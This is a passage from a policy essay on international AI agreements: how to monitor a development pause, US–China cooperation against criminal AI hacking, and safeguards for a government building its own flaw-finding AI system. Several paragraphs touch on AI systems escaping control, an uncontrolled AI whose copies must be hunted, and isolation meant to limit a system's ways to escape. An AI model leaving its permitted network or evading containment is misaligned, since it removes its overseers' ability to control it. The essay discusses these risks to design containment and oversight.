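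Monitoring researchers is feasible because perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier of AI. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort spent on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, and they can be copied and are easier to hide than people.

Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If only the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. If both stop, the gap stays the same. But in Gan's example each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that cheated two years into the pause could catch up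 in 5.7 months.

The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, if the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to at least one of the countries (see the table).

| Conditions | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matching safety research and let each other verify it | 25.5 months |
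| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

These periods depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they aren't forecasts, but all are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A. That proposal, by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. A cap on chip production, which some proposed treaties include, should lengthen these periods, since they end only because computing power grows.

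The example also gives a reason to keep some controls on chips during a pause. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But the follower might reasonably refuse to sign an agreement designed to keep it behind.

All these methods suit limits on superintelligence better than limits on hacking. For some years yet, training a much more powerful model will probably require a large computing centre, but a military hacking agent can run on ordinary machines, and inspectors could hardly search them all. Limits on such agents would have to cover how states use them, for example by ruling out attacks on hospitals. Victims might then notice violations, though they would still have to work out who was responsible.

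### Can rivals act together against criminals?

States can agree to act against gangs, even though such an agreement doesn't bind the gangs themselves. In May 2026 Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Both countries have banks and hospitals that criminals could attack, and neither would have to give up any of its own AI systems to protect them.

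The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September is a small step in this direction. Bessent described it in November as a way to give rapid warning of serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Paul Triolo, a China specialist cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were bad enough to pass on, and have technical staff ready to handle them.

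Cooperation would be harder where a government uses the hackers itself, as Anthropic believes China did in the 2025 espionage case. The strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, so keeping them from criminals would mean asking China to restrict some of its most successful products. The two governments could begin with cases where neither has anything to protect, such as a ransomware gang that attacks hospitals in both countries.

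The American government was pursuing AI agreements with China while racing to stay ahead of it. On November 20, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said in the same interview that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

### The case for some matching anyway

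Suppose a hostile state secretly builds a hacking system better than any model for sale. A government that has ruled out matching it would have to rely on models that will miss some of the flaws its rival finds. The government has no agreement to invoke, and it can't sabotage the system if it doesn't know where the system is. A comparable system of its own could find many of the same flaws first and show which of its networks the rival could break into.

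Relying on companies is also risky, as the June suspension of Anthropic's newest models showed. A government under attack might find, as Hugging Face did, that the models' safeguards block its defenders, and an open-weight model might not be enough against a more capable attacker. The case for matching is even stronger against an AI system that nobody controls, because defenders might need similar abilities to find all its copies.

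This reasoning supports a system that finds flaws and tests defences, but not one that designs pathogens, because owning such a system protects nobody. The dangers of theft, accident and misuse by later officials remain. A supporter of limited matching can reduce them by accepting a narrow purpose, isolation, outside review and a stopping rule.

A *narrow purpose* would let staff use the system to search named software and networks, and require them to report every flaw to whoever can fix it. If they could keep some flaws for spying, those flaws could leak and be used in attacks, as happened with EternalBlue. Staff should also build only what they need to answer the question they are studying. The Bacchus project, which used harmless bacteria, is a better model for this than Clear Vision, which built working bomblets.

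With *isolation*, the system would run in a secure data centre cut off from outside networks, which protects it against theft and gives it fewer ways to escape. However, engineers would have to test it on copies of real networks, which may differ from the originals. It also couldn't chase an escaped system across the internet unless the government gave up much of this protection.

*Outside review* means that people who don't work for the agency can see the records and halt the programme. They might include judges, legislators and experts from allied countries. An ally's refusal to build something similar would be a useful warning. Each extra person with access makes a leak more likely, so reviewers should be able to examine the system's work without getting a copy of its parameters.

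A *stopping rule* sets out in advance what evidence would end the programme. The government might agree to stop if the chance that its rival has such a system falls below 10%. In the earlier example of an enemy's bomb project, two searches that found nothing would have been enough. The rule could also end the programme once a commercial model did the same work as well, or if the system left its permitted network. A trained model costs almost nothing to keep, so stopping would have to include deleting every copy of the parameters, with the outside reviewers present to confirm it.
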